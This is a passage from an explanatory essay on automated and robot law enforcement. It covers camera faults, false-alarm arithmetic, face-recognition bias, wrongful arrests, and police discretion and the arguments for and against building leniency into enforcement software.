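Repairing the cameras took even longer. In December 2025, National Highways announced a data check to prevent further wrongful prosecutions, but it was still not in place ten months later (Ames, 2026, *Speed camera go-slow continues*). Joint tests with the Home Office then revealed a second possible fault from the same upgrade. National Highways used modelling to estimate that the conditions that could trigger this fault had a probability of at most 0.1 per cent, and officials had no evidence that it had affected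 enforcement.

The Home Office nevertheless revoked the cameras' type approval, the status that makes it easier to use their data as evidence in court. It had concluded that nobody could fix the problems to its satisfaction within a reasonable time, according to Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026). National Highways is ending its enforcement contract with Verra Mobility. The signs still display variable limits, and extra patrols and other cameras now help enforce them. A city that had replaced its officers with robots would have fewer people to send on such patrols.

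### A separate instruction for every situation

A variable speed limit is the same for every driver on a stretch of road, but the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett think law could become much more specific. *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) describes their idea of "microdirectives". The legislature would set a broad aim, such as reducing road deaths without slowing traffic too much. Machines would turn that aim into a vast number of instructions for particular situations and send each person the one that applied. A driver might see a limit of 48 mph on the dashboard, then 41 mph when it starts to rain.

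Casey and Niblett hope to combine the clarity of a rule with the flexibility of a standard. A microdirective could give people better notice than a standard does now, because they would receive the instruction before they acted. Under a standard, a court decides what "reasonable care" required only after the accident.

This would spare a robot enforcer from having to interpret "reasonable care", but calculating a speed limit from that aim would still require someone to make a difficult choice about how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one death. Whoever sets that figure influences every limit in the catalogue.

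The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jonathon Penney object to the idea in *AI and Microdirectives* (2023). They imagine people receiving legal instructions all day from a system so complex that nobody can explain how it works. The system would detect when someone ignored an instruction, and prosecutors could use that as evidence.

Drivers can obey a 41 mph limit without knowing the reason for it, as most do with ordinary limits, but the reason matters when they appeal. A driver appealing over a posted limit can ask whether the council followed the proper procedure and whether the sign was visible. If the limit was a microdirective, the driver might need to show that the system misread the weather or had no good reason to choose 41 mph, which is impossible if nobody can reconstruct the calculation.

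The number of instructions is also a problem. If a city sent 100,000 drivers a new limit every minute, it would issue 6 million instructions an hour, about as many as the total activations on the faulty English cameras since 2021. If one in 2,260 didn't match the limit the robots enforced, drivers would be given the wrong limit about 2,650 times an hour. The real rate could be much higher or lower. A safer design would have each car confirm that it had displayed the instruction, and the robots would enforce only confirmed instructions. Drivers who turned off the display would have to obey an ordinary posted limit; otherwise, people would turn it off to avoid enforcement.

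In *Personalized Law* (2021), Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat make a related proposal, that rules should vary from person to person. An experienced driver with a clean record might have a higher speed limit than a beginner. They argue that uniform rules are often too strict for some people and too lax for others. A robot enforcing personalised law would have to identify people before it knew which rule applied to them, whereas in the red-light example it could detect the offence first and identify the cyclist afterwards. If it misidentified someone, it could treat lawful behaviour as an offence.

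### Public, stable and not retroactive

Lon Fuller, who debated the park rule with H.L.A. Hart, later listed eight ways to fail at making law in *The Morality of Law* (1964). They include keeping rules from the people who must follow them, changing rules too often, making them retroactive, and enforcing something different from what the authorities announced. The English cameras failed in the last of these ways. The law was public and sensible, but the cameras sometimes enforced a different limit.

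Real-time law can still be public if people can see the current rule and check it later. The English fault became known because everyone could see the sign and a driver happened to be filming. Other road users can't see a personal instruction on someone's dashboard, so they have nothing to compare. An authority could publish the method behind the instructions and give each person a permanent copy of their own, but comparing copies would do little to reveal mistakes if people were supposed to have different limits.

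Frequent changes need not make the law unstable. Traffic lights change every minute or so, but the rule about stopping at red stays the same. A variable speed limit works in a similar way, since drivers always have to follow the number on the sign. Microdirectives could work this way for decisions that people make from moment to moment. They would suit planning law badly, because someone halfway through building a house can't adjust to a new height limit the way a driver adjusts to a new speed limit. Unlike changing a number on a sign, retraining the software can alter how the system weighs safety against delay. A legislature could let machines set a speed limit between 40 and 70 mph and still require a public decision before anyone changed how they set it.

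Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids retroactive punishment for criminal offences, but a fleet with a large video archive would make it technically easy. If a council banned cycling on Market Street today, it could search last month's footage for cyclists and issue fines in an afternoon. The same kind of search would be useful after a fault, to find everyone owed a refund. The software should therefore check each recording against the law in force at the moment of recording, and use a later rule only to cancel or reduce a penalty.

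## Recognising an offence, and how often the machine is wrong

A robot with a correct and current copy of the law still has to work out what is happening. Suppose a robot enforcer detects breaking glass and points its camera at a man reaching through a car window. Before it treats him as a thief, it must establish what happened, who he is, and whether his intentions, any excuse and the circumstances make it an offence.

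The robot can easily detect the broken window, because its camera and microphone both recorded it. Identifying the man is harder, because the closest photograph in a police database may show someone who merely looks like him. Deciding whether he is a thief is harder still, because that depends on his intent, as it did with the traveller who picked up a stranger's suitcase. He may have broken the window because he locked his keys in his own car. A sharper camera would help the robot identify him but would not show what he intended.

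A buyer therefore learns little from an accuracy figure of 99 per cent without knowing which of these tasks it describes. If a robot were right 95 per cent of the time on each of the three, and its mistakes were unrelated, it would get all three right about 86 per cent of the time.

How hard an offence is to recognise also depends on the law. Isaacs and colleagues report that police in Singapore have used robots against smoking in prohibited areas, an offence that can be identified almost entirely from the act and the place. Tunisian police used robots to enforce a curfew during the pandemic. A camera can show that a woman is outdoors at 11 p.m., but not that she is a nurse on her way to a night shift. The faulty English speed cameras misapplied the law by comparing a car's speed with an outdated limit.

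### Why most alarms can be false

Most people who pass a patrol robot are doing nothing illegal, but the robot could wrongly flag any of them. The share of alarms that are correct depends on the base rate, *b* (the share of people observed who are offending), the detection rate, *d* (the share of offenders the robot flags), and the false-positive rate, *f* (the share of innocent people it flags).

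Share of alarms that are correct = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a fleet observes 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are offending. It detects 99 per cent of offenders and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else. That gives 990 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones from the 999,000 innocent people, so about one alarm in six is correct.

The same machine does much better or worse when the base rate changes:

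| Offenders among those observed | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 4,500 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 4,950 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 4,995 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | about 5,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

A robot looking for speeding drivers on an open road might fall near the top of this table. One looking for guns in a school would be at the bottom or below it.

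Overall accuracy is a misleading measure when offenders are rare. With one offender in 1,000, the machine is right about 99.5 per cent of people, but a machine that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.9 per cent. Catching every offender would add only ten correct alarms per million people checked. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05 per cent would help more, because it would leave about 500 false alarms per million and make two alarms in three correct.

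If a second detector with the original error rates checked the 5,985 people flagged, it would flag about 980 offenders and only 25 innocent people again. This works only if the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated. Two robots running the same software would probably both mistake the same umbrella for a rifle.

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up for someone who passes robots regularly. A person who passes one robot a day, with a 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, has an 84 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming each day's result is independent. In practice, a man who resembles a wanted person might set off an alarm every week while most of his neighbours never do.

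### Cameras that look for phones and number plates

Queensland's roadside cameras flag many more possible offences than officials can prove. Their software looks for drivers who are holding phones or not wearing seatbelts. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), it made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and discarded 98.7 per cent of them. Reviewers at the company that runs the cameras looked at the remaining 2.7 million, and the state revenue office checked possible offences again before issuing any fine. This led to about 114,000 fines, roughly one for every 24 assessments that the software passed on. The number of fines comes from the audit and also appears in iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*.

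The other 23 drivers were not necessarily innocent. Reviewers may have dropped blurred pictures of real offences, and one photograph can produce more than one assessment. The high volume is partly deliberate, since it lets people check more of the software's findings while its accuracy improves. But a fleet with no reviewers would have to either issue fines for all 2.7 million findings or use a stricter setting that let more offenders go.

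The evidence on number-plate reader errors is mostly a list of cases. *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), from the Institute for Justice, a campaigning law firm, describes one in Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026. A camera misread the plate of an SUV, and officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back. Cases like this show how serious a misreading can be but not how common misreadings are, because nobody has compared them with the number of correct readings. A robot could avoid some of these errors by checking that the vehicle's make and colour match the record for the plate.

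### The gun alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert, a system that searches images from the school district's cameras for guns, flagged him as possibly armed. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and they found an empty crisp packet.

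According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff reviewed and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. A robot enforcer that acted directly on the alert would have confronted Allen at 7:04, before anyone could cancel the alert.

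A company spokesperson blamed the error on the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education instead concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand triggered it, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of the report. He was holding an unidentified item near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, which is also how people hold phones and wallets.

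School officials said that the system had worked as intended. That claim is defensible if the system's job is to send possible threats to a human. It had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to police. A share this low is to be expected when guns are rare, though some of the other alerts may have involved real objects that posed no danger. Less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, another alert led police to search nearby Parkville High School, where they found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database's *Baltimore County Public Schools community*.

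The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not consider race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. The inspector general's reasoning is incomplete, because a detector can make more mistakes about one group than another even without data on who belongs to which group. Checking for this would require counting false alarms by group, the kind of test that has been done on face recognition.

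### Putting a name to a face

Face-recognition software converts a face into a set of numbers and looks for stored faces with similar numbers. It reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold, which the operator can change. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people the police want, but also more innocent lookalikes. Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. If software confused two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of 19 million photographs would produce about 19 false matches.

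The National Physical Laboratory (2026), which tests facial recognition for British policing, measures how often the software finds people who are on a watchlist and how often it wrongly matches people who are not. Its results for an older system, which searched more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, became public in December 2025. *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* (Quinn) reports that, at a low threshold, the false-positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. In 10,000 searches for each group, all for people not in the database, those rates would mean wrong matches in 4, 400 and 550 searches respectively.

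Those rates would be disastrous on a patrol robot. Suppose it scanned a million white people and a million Black people, one in every 1,000 of each group was wanted, and it recognised 99 per cent of the wanted people. About 71 per cent of its alarms about white people would be right, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms about Black people.

Police had reason to prefer the low threshold because it gave them more potential suspects. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained when a more accurate version of the system gave them fewer, and successfully lobbied to keep using the biased one. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed not to have known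 of the bias.

Gaps this large can be avoided. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent testing, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy notes that the laboratory's 2023 test of the Metropolitan Police's live system found very few false positives and no significant differences by race, age or gender when the threshold was 0.6 or higher. A police authority buying a fleet would need test results at the threshold it planned to use, and new results before anyone lowered it.

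Police in the United States have jailed people because of wrong face recognition matches. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes her case and counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026. Other counts are higher. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls Robert Dillon the fifteenth person wrongfully arrested after a match.

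Dillon is white, but most of the others are Black. Biased algorithms are one possible cause, though the same article notes that the top-ranked ones now show very small differences between groups. The pattern could also come from which photographs police hold and whom they search for. The counts don't give an error rate, because they leave out both the searches that led to correct arrests and the wrongful arrests that nobody publicised.

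Software reported a "93 percent match" between Dillon and surveillance footage, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. Prosecutors filed no charges. A similarity score measures how alike two images are, not the chance that they show the same person. That chance also depends on how many other people look equally similar and on whether the culprit is in the database.

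A witness is a weaker second check than it appears. In several cases, police put the person the software had matched into a photo line-up beside people who looked less like the suspect. Witnesses picked the lookalike, and ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. Both errors came from the same resemblance, so the witness's agreement with the software added little evidence.

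### Robots that look for suspicious behaviour

The hardest version of the task is to watch a street and pick out whatever looks wrong. Zhou, Park and colleagues built and tested a system for this with police in Virginia (*Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, 2026). They worked with five officers to draw up a list of 38 events of interest, starting from 13,234 campus crime records and ten existing video collections. The list includes robbery and assault, but also loitering, crowd gathering, falling over and wearing a face mask, which are often legal.

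A ground robot then filmed 20 patrols on a university campus while 22 student actors performed 156 scripted events among ordinary passers-by. Software marked the people and vehicles in the footage and passed it to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that has since been replaced, which was told to act as an expert surveillance analyst. The researchers cut the videos into 30-second segments for scoring. Three people labelled each segment, and it counted as abnormal if at least two of them labelled it that way.

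The system found 66 per cent of the abnormal segments, and 47 per cent of its alarms were correct. Without the added steps, Gemini found only 36 per cent of the abnormal segments, but 70 per cent of its alarms were correct. Zhou and colleagues accepted more false alarms because they intended officers to check every alarm.

Almost a third of the segments in these campus results were also abnormal, far more than on a normal patrol. The published figures imply that the system wrongly flagged roughly a third of the normal segments. At that rate, a robot on an uneventful eight-hour patrol would raise nearly 400 false alarms. If one segment in 1,000 were abnormal, only about one alarm in 500 would be right. A newer model would probably do better, but it would have to do much better for most of its alarms to be right.

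Despite these numbers, the nine officers who tried the system on invented investigations all thought it saved a lot of work compared with watching the footage themselves. Six said they could dismiss many false alarms at a glance, often from a single picture. They also noticed that the system tended to miss events that were small, brief, badly lit or near the edge of the frame.

But they valued it as a way to find video worth watching. One detective said that "AI can't testify in court; we still have to make the final call". In the earlier interviews, a captain pointed out that a parked vehicle could be making a delivery or preparing for a crime. Another officer said that a gathering may be acceptable in public but suspicious on private property. Officers also said that whether an event matters could depend on a police department's staffing and priorities. A robot fleet would either ignore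 those differences by using one definition of suspicious behaviour, or need a separate definition for each place.

### Are people any better?

Defenders of such machines can fairly reply that witnesses misidentify strangers and officers misread situations. The American arrests are evidence of this, because in each one a human decided to act on the match. Woodruff's pregnancy was plain to anyone who compared her with the footage. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* describes a New York case in which the suspect was an Amazon delivery driver, but police did not ask Amazon who the driver was. The city's police department disputes that it has made false arrests based on face-recognition matches.

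Some evidence directly compares people and software at matching faces, and it favours good software. In 2018, P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues published a test in which forensic face examiners, untrained students and four algorithms judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The best algorithm performed about as well as the trained examiners and far better than the students. Combining one examiner's judgement with that algorithm's gave better results than combining the judgements of two examiners.

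That test covered only identifying who is in a picture. To compare robots with officers on the whole job, researchers would have to show both the same street scenes and count each one's wrong accusations and missed offences. Zhou and colleagues' footage could be used for part of such a trial, but they compared their system only with other software.

The comparison would also have to allow for how many people the officer and the robot each examine. Suppose an officer stops ten people a day and is wrong about two of them. A robot that scans 20,000 passers-by a day with a false-positive rate of 0.05 per cent wrongly flags about ten. It may catch many offenders whom the officer would never have noticed, but it would need a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 to accuse no more innocent people than the officer does.

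## What is lost when no officer can decline to enforce

A robot enforcer without human oversight can apply the right law to the right person and still issue a fine that most police officers would not, because it has only the leniency programmed into it. Officers have enforcement discretion, the power to decide whether and how to enforce a law that someone has broken. In the United States, police can typically enforce any criminal statute and can typically choose whether to do so, according to CALI's *Enforcement Decisions*, a chapter of a criminal law casebook.

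Suppose a woman drives at 68 mph on an empty 50 mph road at 2 a.m., taking a neighbour with chest pains to hospital. An ambulance could have reached him in ten minutes, so a court might reject a defence of necessity. An officer who stops her can look at the man and then decide whether to write a ticket, let her go, call the hospital, or drive ahead of her with the siren on. A robot would measure her speed, read her number plate and send the fine.

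Econlib's *Fewer Rules, Better People*, an article about a book by the philosopher Barry Lam, explains his distinction between two kinds of discretion. Interpretive discretion is deciding whether a law applies to a case, and selective discretion is deciding whether to enforce a law that does apply. A programmer who wrote a perfect exception for medical emergencies would have dealt only with interpretive discretion. An officer who lets a driver go despite knowing she has no legal excuse is using selective discretion.

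### What officers do with the choice

Officers often let minor offences go. Donnelly (1962), in *Police Authority and Practices*, wrote that a police officer informally settles more cases than he takes to court, and called this an administrative and moral necessity. Herman Goldstein, in *Police Discretion* (1963), described the alternative, "full enforcement", in which police must arrest and charge every offender and cannot ignore an offence or give a warning instead. They would have to charge even a teenager who cycles ten metres along the pavement to get round a parked lorry.

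Discretion also lets police set priorities. *Channeling Police Discretion* describes "focused deterrence", an approach that began with the Boston police's response to youth violence in the 1990s. Police choose people, places and behaviours to target, such as a violent gang, and use every available law against them. A fleet of robots could watch for far more offences at once, but someone would still have to decide where to put the robots and which cases should go to court.

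Legislatures rely on discretion too, because they often pass laws they don't expect police to enforce fully. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, gives the example of Interstate 270 in Maryland, where the posted limit is 55 mph and a driver who kept to it would risk being hit from behind. He calls strict laws with little enforcement "optimal hypocrisy". Activists get the law they asked for, while the more numerous moderate voters hardly notice it. A robot fleet that enforced the posted limit would end this compromise without a legislative vote.

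Police discretion is a problem because hardly anyone can see how officers use it. Joseph Goldstein's *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process* (1960, reprinted 1998) points out that decisions not to enforce the law are seldom reviewed, although they determine which cases reach prosecutors and judges. His examples include police who give up a drug charge in exchange for information about another offender, and police who drop a serious assault case unless the victim signs a complaint. Goldstein wanted procedures for continual review of such decisions. He also thought police had a duty not to enforce the criminal law outside certain bounds.

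Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, made a similar case in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He wrote that police are "among the most important policy-makers of our entire society". According to law professor Frank Remington's review, Davis thought that every kind of government decision has a best point between fixed rules and total discretion. In his view, authorities should find that point, then confine, structure and check the discretion that remains. They might limit which offences an officer can overlook, publish the acceptable reasons for doing so, and have a supervisor review a sample of cases.

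A robot fleet would do well on some of these tests. Each robot could record every offence it overlooked under its rules, so a police board could count them by street and by hour, which is impossible with human officers. But the discretion would belong to whoever wrote the rules, and they would never meet the woman or her neighbour.

### Slowing one stage when another speeds up

Hartzog and colleagues divide law enforcement into three stages: surveillance, which detects a possible offence; analysis, which decides who is guilty; and action, which carries out the penalty. They argue that a city that automates one stage to make it faster and more predictable should deliberately preserve slowness and human choice in another. For example, a city that installs cameras should have people review the pictures, and a city that automates the review should have people hear the appeals.

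When each fine takes an officer twenty minutes, a city has a reason to save that time for offences that matter. That reason disappears if robots can issue fines for almost nothing, and the revenue may encourage the city to issue more of them. Philadelphia's red-light cameras, for example, brought in $17 million in 2013.

Enforcement can be much slower when an officer has to check every case. Steve Silva, the officer who checked Modesto's red-light cases, had about 40 each morning, and they took him a few hours. The 15 robots in Hangzhou each issue about 110 to 125 warnings a day. If every warning were a fine and an officer had to check it at Silva's pace, assuming three hours for 40 cases, the city would need about 16 full-time officers, which is more officers than robots. The city would have to hire them, issue fewer fines or shorten the checks. Hartzog and colleagues would presumably prefer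 fewer fines.

Iowa City went further and drafted an ordinance that banned automatic traffic enforcement unless an officer was present, witnessed the offence and personally issued the ticket on the spot. This preserves the officer's discretion but gives up most of the savings. A city could also use what Hartzog and colleagues call a governor, a legal or technical limit on what a system may do. Their example is the rule that police must get authorisation before they tap a phone, even though the equipment could record far more calls. For a fleet of police robots, a governor might cap the number of fines each robot can issue per day.

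Hartzog and colleagues also want to leave room for countermeasures, such as masks that defeat face recognition. Countermeasures are the least convincing part of their theory for preserving leniency. A mask protects a burglar as well as a peaceful protester, and it doesn't help the woman driving to hospital. The human reviewer is better because a person can consider her reasons. But a reviewer may also be prejudiced, and Hartzog and colleagues accept that eliminating discretion has advantages in some areas.

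It also matters when people review the cases. Review before the fines go out means a delay for the city, while review only on appeal takes drivers' time and causes them worry, and a driver who can't take a morning off work may pay the fine instead of appealing.

### A duty not to enforce everything

The philosopher and law scholar W. Robert Thomas goes further in a 2024 essay, arguing that even a state with plenty of money would have a duty not to enforce its laws maximally, meaning at some arbitrarily high rate. A strong enough reason on the other side can outweigh this duty. Most people assume instead that the state has a duty to enforce its laws, and that it fails to enforce some of them only because it lacks the money.

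His first reason is that maximal enforcement wastes money that could pay for other things, such as mending roads. Cheap robots would weaken this argument but not his others. One is that maximal enforcement requires oppressive surveillance. He cites Operation LASER, a Los Angeles police programme in which police contacted targeted people, directly or through their friends and relatives, sometimes thirty or more times a week. Another is that it treats citizens as people who behave well only under threat. This may be self-defeating, because people who once obeyed a law for good reasons may come to obey it only when a machine is nearby.

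Thomas also argues that breaking laws can help a society learn whether those laws are good. Lax enforcement of marijuana laws let people judge the drug's effects for themselves, and lax enforcement of sodomy laws made it easier for gay couples to live together openly, which helped change public opinion. If robot police had enforced those laws completely, fewer people would have had experiences that cast doubt on them. This is plausible but hard to test, since attitudes changed for many reasons.

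He also argues that even neutral enforcement would fall mainly on people whose offences are easy to detect, because senior managers can hide misconduct inside a company and afford good lawyers. Street robots would make this imbalance worse, because they could catch nearly everyone who drinks beer in a park where it is banned but nobody who falsifies accounts in an office.

Thomas admits he can't say how far the duty extends beyond ruling out maximal enforcement. He also finds it hard to imagine an official citing such a general duty as a reason to let a particular offender go, and suggests that it may apply to the design of institutions instead. A city could meet that kind of duty with a robot fleet by deciding how much to enforce before it switches the robots on.

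### Why not repeal the law instead?

One reply to both arguments is that a bad law should be repealed or changed. If nobody wants drivers to keep to 55 mph on Interstate 270, Maryland can raise the limit. Leaving the law in place gives police a charge they can use against almost anyone. The US Department of Justice found an example of this in Ferguson, Missouri, which it investigated after a police officer shot and killed the teenager Michael Brown in 2014. Black residents made up about two-thirds of the city's population but received 95 per cent of the charges for "manner of walking in roadway".

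Lax enforcement also harms people. In *Government-to-Robot Enforcement*, a paper about suing the makers of automated legal software, Morse (2019) gives examples that include workers whose employers under-report their hours.

Thomas answers the repeal objection by imagining two societies. Core City has repealed all but a few essential laws, such as those against murder, assault and robbery, which it enforces maximally. Broad Society has many overlapping laws and enforces them selectively. Thomas prefers Broad Society, partly because Core City could still be oppressive, for example by following every resident all day to prevent every assault. He also values some laws that Core City would consider redundant, such as specific laws against domestic violence, because a conviction under them condemns the betrayal of trust as well as the violence.

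The comparison shows that repealing bad laws would not settle how intensively to enforce good ones, but it is less persuasive as a defence of keeping bad laws. Thomas accepts that someone could reasonably want both Core City's short list of laws and Broad Society's restraint in enforcing them. Repeal would not help the driver in the example, because a 50 mph limit may be sensible on that road and she is an exception that the legislature had no reason to consider.

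Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that the most effective way to get a bad law repealed was to enforce it strictly. The water utility in Fresno, California, later ran something close to a test of this. Since the mid-1990s the city had allowed people to water their gardens on only three nights a week in summer. Five part-time "water cops" looked for offenders. In 2016, 68 per cent of households broke the rule at least once, and the city punished only 0.4 per cent of violations.

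In the summer of 2018, Browne, Gazze and colleagues worked with the city to assign households at random to the water cops or to automated enforcement (*Man vs. Machine*, 2023). Their final sample had 88,904 households. Every house already had a smart meter that sent a reading every fifteen minutes. The meters can't distinguish a sprinkler from a shower, so the system treated a household as watering its garden if it used more than 300, 500 or 700 gallons in a forbidden hour. Which of the three limits applied was also assigned at random.

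Automated enforcement raised the share of households fined from 0.1 per cent to 14.3 per cent. Violations fell by 17 per cent and summer water use by about 3 per cent, as the city wanted, but complaints and disputes rose by 1,102 per cent. The city stopped issuing penalties for 12 days in August so that its staff could catch up with the calls. It later suspended fines, weakened the watering rules and adopted new ones that in effect outlawed automated enforcement.

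The episode gives Grant's argument some support, because the rule survived two decades of lax enforcement but not one summer of strict enforcement. But the rule was reasonable for a dry city, and the city abandoned automated enforcement even though it was saving water. Wealthier households and heavy water users also complained more often than others. If most complaints come from people used to being heard by officials, strict enforcement will tend to get rid of the laws that annoy them. A fleet that mostly fined people with less influence might never provoke enough complaints to change anything.

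### The case for treating everyone alike

Officers are not equally lenient with everyone. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues, 2020) examined about 95 million traffic stops. To separate prejudice from differences in driving, the researchers compared stops made at the same time of evening, when it is light in some seasons and dark in others. Black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when officers have more trouble seeing a driver's race. Officers also searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than they required for white drivers.

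Goncalves and Mello's *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021) examined leniency in speeding tickets. Florida's fines increase sharply at 10 mph over the limit, and highway patrol officers often recorded faster drivers as going only 9 mph over. They did this less often for minority drivers than for white ones, and Goncalves and Mello estimated that about 42 per cent of officers discriminated in this way. Speed cameras don't allow this leniency, so drivers who rarely receive it may benefit from the loss of officers' discretion.

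Automatic enforcement might also reduce the number of police stops. Hartzog and colleagues cite the law professor Elizabeth Joh, who notes that police often use a minor traffic offence as a pretext to look for evidence of something else. If cameras dealt with minor offences, officers would have fewer pretexts. But a robot that could search people would bring the pretext back, because its operator could program it to treat every minor offence as grounds for a search.

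Automated fines change behaviour. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, studied speed cameras in Říčany, a town outside Prague, with records of more than a million cars. The cameras recorded every car's speed, but drivers got a ticket only if they were at least 14 km/h over the limit. Drivers did not know this threshold, so those just above it were much like those just below it, apart from the ticket. After a ticket, the share of journeys on which a car broke the limit fell from 30 to 20 per cent, and the chance of another ticket fell by 70 per cent. Both effects lasted for at least two years, and drivers did not appear to make up for lost time by speeding where there were no cameras.

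The evidence from Říčany that automated tickets work is strong, though it comes from one town and doesn't compare cameras with police officers. It also doesn't show that a fleet of police robots should operate without human approval. A driver who learned from a ticket in the post would presumably have learned the same lesson if a clerk had checked the photograph first.

The size of the fine mattered much less. In Říčany, tickets for $85 had little more effect on most drivers than tickets for $40. In Fresno, cutting fines to half or a quarter of the usual level did not increase violations. Legislatures often set fines high because police catch so few offenders. If police catch one speeding journey in 100 and the fine is $200, speeding costs an average of $2 a journey. A fleet that caught every speeding journey would raise the average to $200 without anyone changing the law. The two studies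 suggest that a city with such a fleet could cut its fines steeply and still deter most people.

A machine can apply the same rule to everyone and still produce unequal results. In 2022 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published an analysis of millions of tickets from Chicago's speed and red-light cameras. From 2015 to 2019, households in mostly Black and mostly Hispanic ZIP codes received tickets at about twice the rate of households in mostly white ones, even though the cameras did not use race to decide whom to ticket. ProPublica linked part of the difference to road design, since wide streets encourage speeding and some of the busiest cameras stood on wide streets in Black neighbourhoods.

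A higher rate of tickets does not prove unfairness. The drivers may have been speeding, and people who live beside fast roads benefit when traffic slows. But the city built those roads, and a $100 ticket hurts a poor household more than a rich one, especially once late fees are added. A human officer could take some of this into account, though the Florida evidence suggests that many would not do so fairly. A fleet's managers would have to address it through where the robots are placed, how high the fines are and how the streets are designed.

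### Writing leniency into the software

Much human leniency follows a pattern, which suggests that programmers could copy some of it. *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (2025) argues that prosecutors regularly enforce a law in some situations and ignore it in others. Police who never stop drivers for going 5 mph over the limit are also following an unwritten rule.

A tolerance is the easiest form of leniency to program. It spares people who barely break the law, but a driver going 18 mph over the limit would still get a fine, however good her reason. If the city publishes the tolerance, some drivers will treat it as the real limit. If the city keeps it secret, drivers will fear a ticket at any speed above the legal limit. Most ticketed drivers in Říčany slowed to just below the legal limit because they had not worked out that the cameras ignored the first 14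 km/h over it. Dušek and Traxler see this as a possible advantage of secrecy. But a secret tolerance also means that the authorities enforce a different law from the one they publish, which is one of Fuller's eight failures.

A programmed tolerance is also very easy to change. In March 2021, Chicago lowered the threshold for speed camera tickets from 10 mph over the limit to 6. Officers given the same instruction might have kept using their own judgement, but every camera in the city could apply the new number at once.

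A robot could instead give a warning first, as the Hangzhou robots do, and a warning may achieve much of what a fine does. *Automated Enforcement of Irrigation Regulations and Social Pressure for Water Conservation*, by West, Fairlie and colleagues, found that automated warnings about watering saved a substantial amount of water, although households moved some of their use to hours when the rules did not apply. According to Browne and colleagues, warned households used 31 per cent less water, and the city never introduced the fines it had threatened.

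To determine whether this is somebody's first offence, however, a robot has to identify the person and keep a record. An officer can warn a stranger without doing either, but a fleet that warned everybody once would need a file on everybody it had warned, including people who had only dropped a sweet wrapper. A warning would also be too lenient for some first offences, such as driving at 90 mph past a school.

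Programmers could also make the leniency random, for example by having each robot cancel one fine in five. This would reduce the number of fines without favouring anyone's race, accent or clothes. But the woman driving to hospital would have the same chance of escaping a fine as a man racing his friends. If two neighbours committed the same offence on the same morning and only one had to pay, nobody could give that person a reason other than chance.

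A better design might let people give their reasons. The robot could message the driver, who could reply that she was taking someone to hospital. The system would hold the fine until she sent proof that the patient had arrived. This would probably work for common excuses that leave a record. Someone speeding home because a frightened child had called would have no such record, and neither would someone who had just had the worst day of their life. Officers sometimes let such people go because they believe them.

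A language model could read those explanations and decide which ones deserved mercy. This would come closer to an officer's judgement than any tolerance could. But any bias in the model would affect cases across the whole city, so if it favoured fluent writing, everyone who wrote badly would be at a disadvantage. People would also soon share the explanations that had worked, and others would copy them.

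### When police refuse an order

An officer's power to decline to fine a driver can matter much more in other cases. Governments need many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse.

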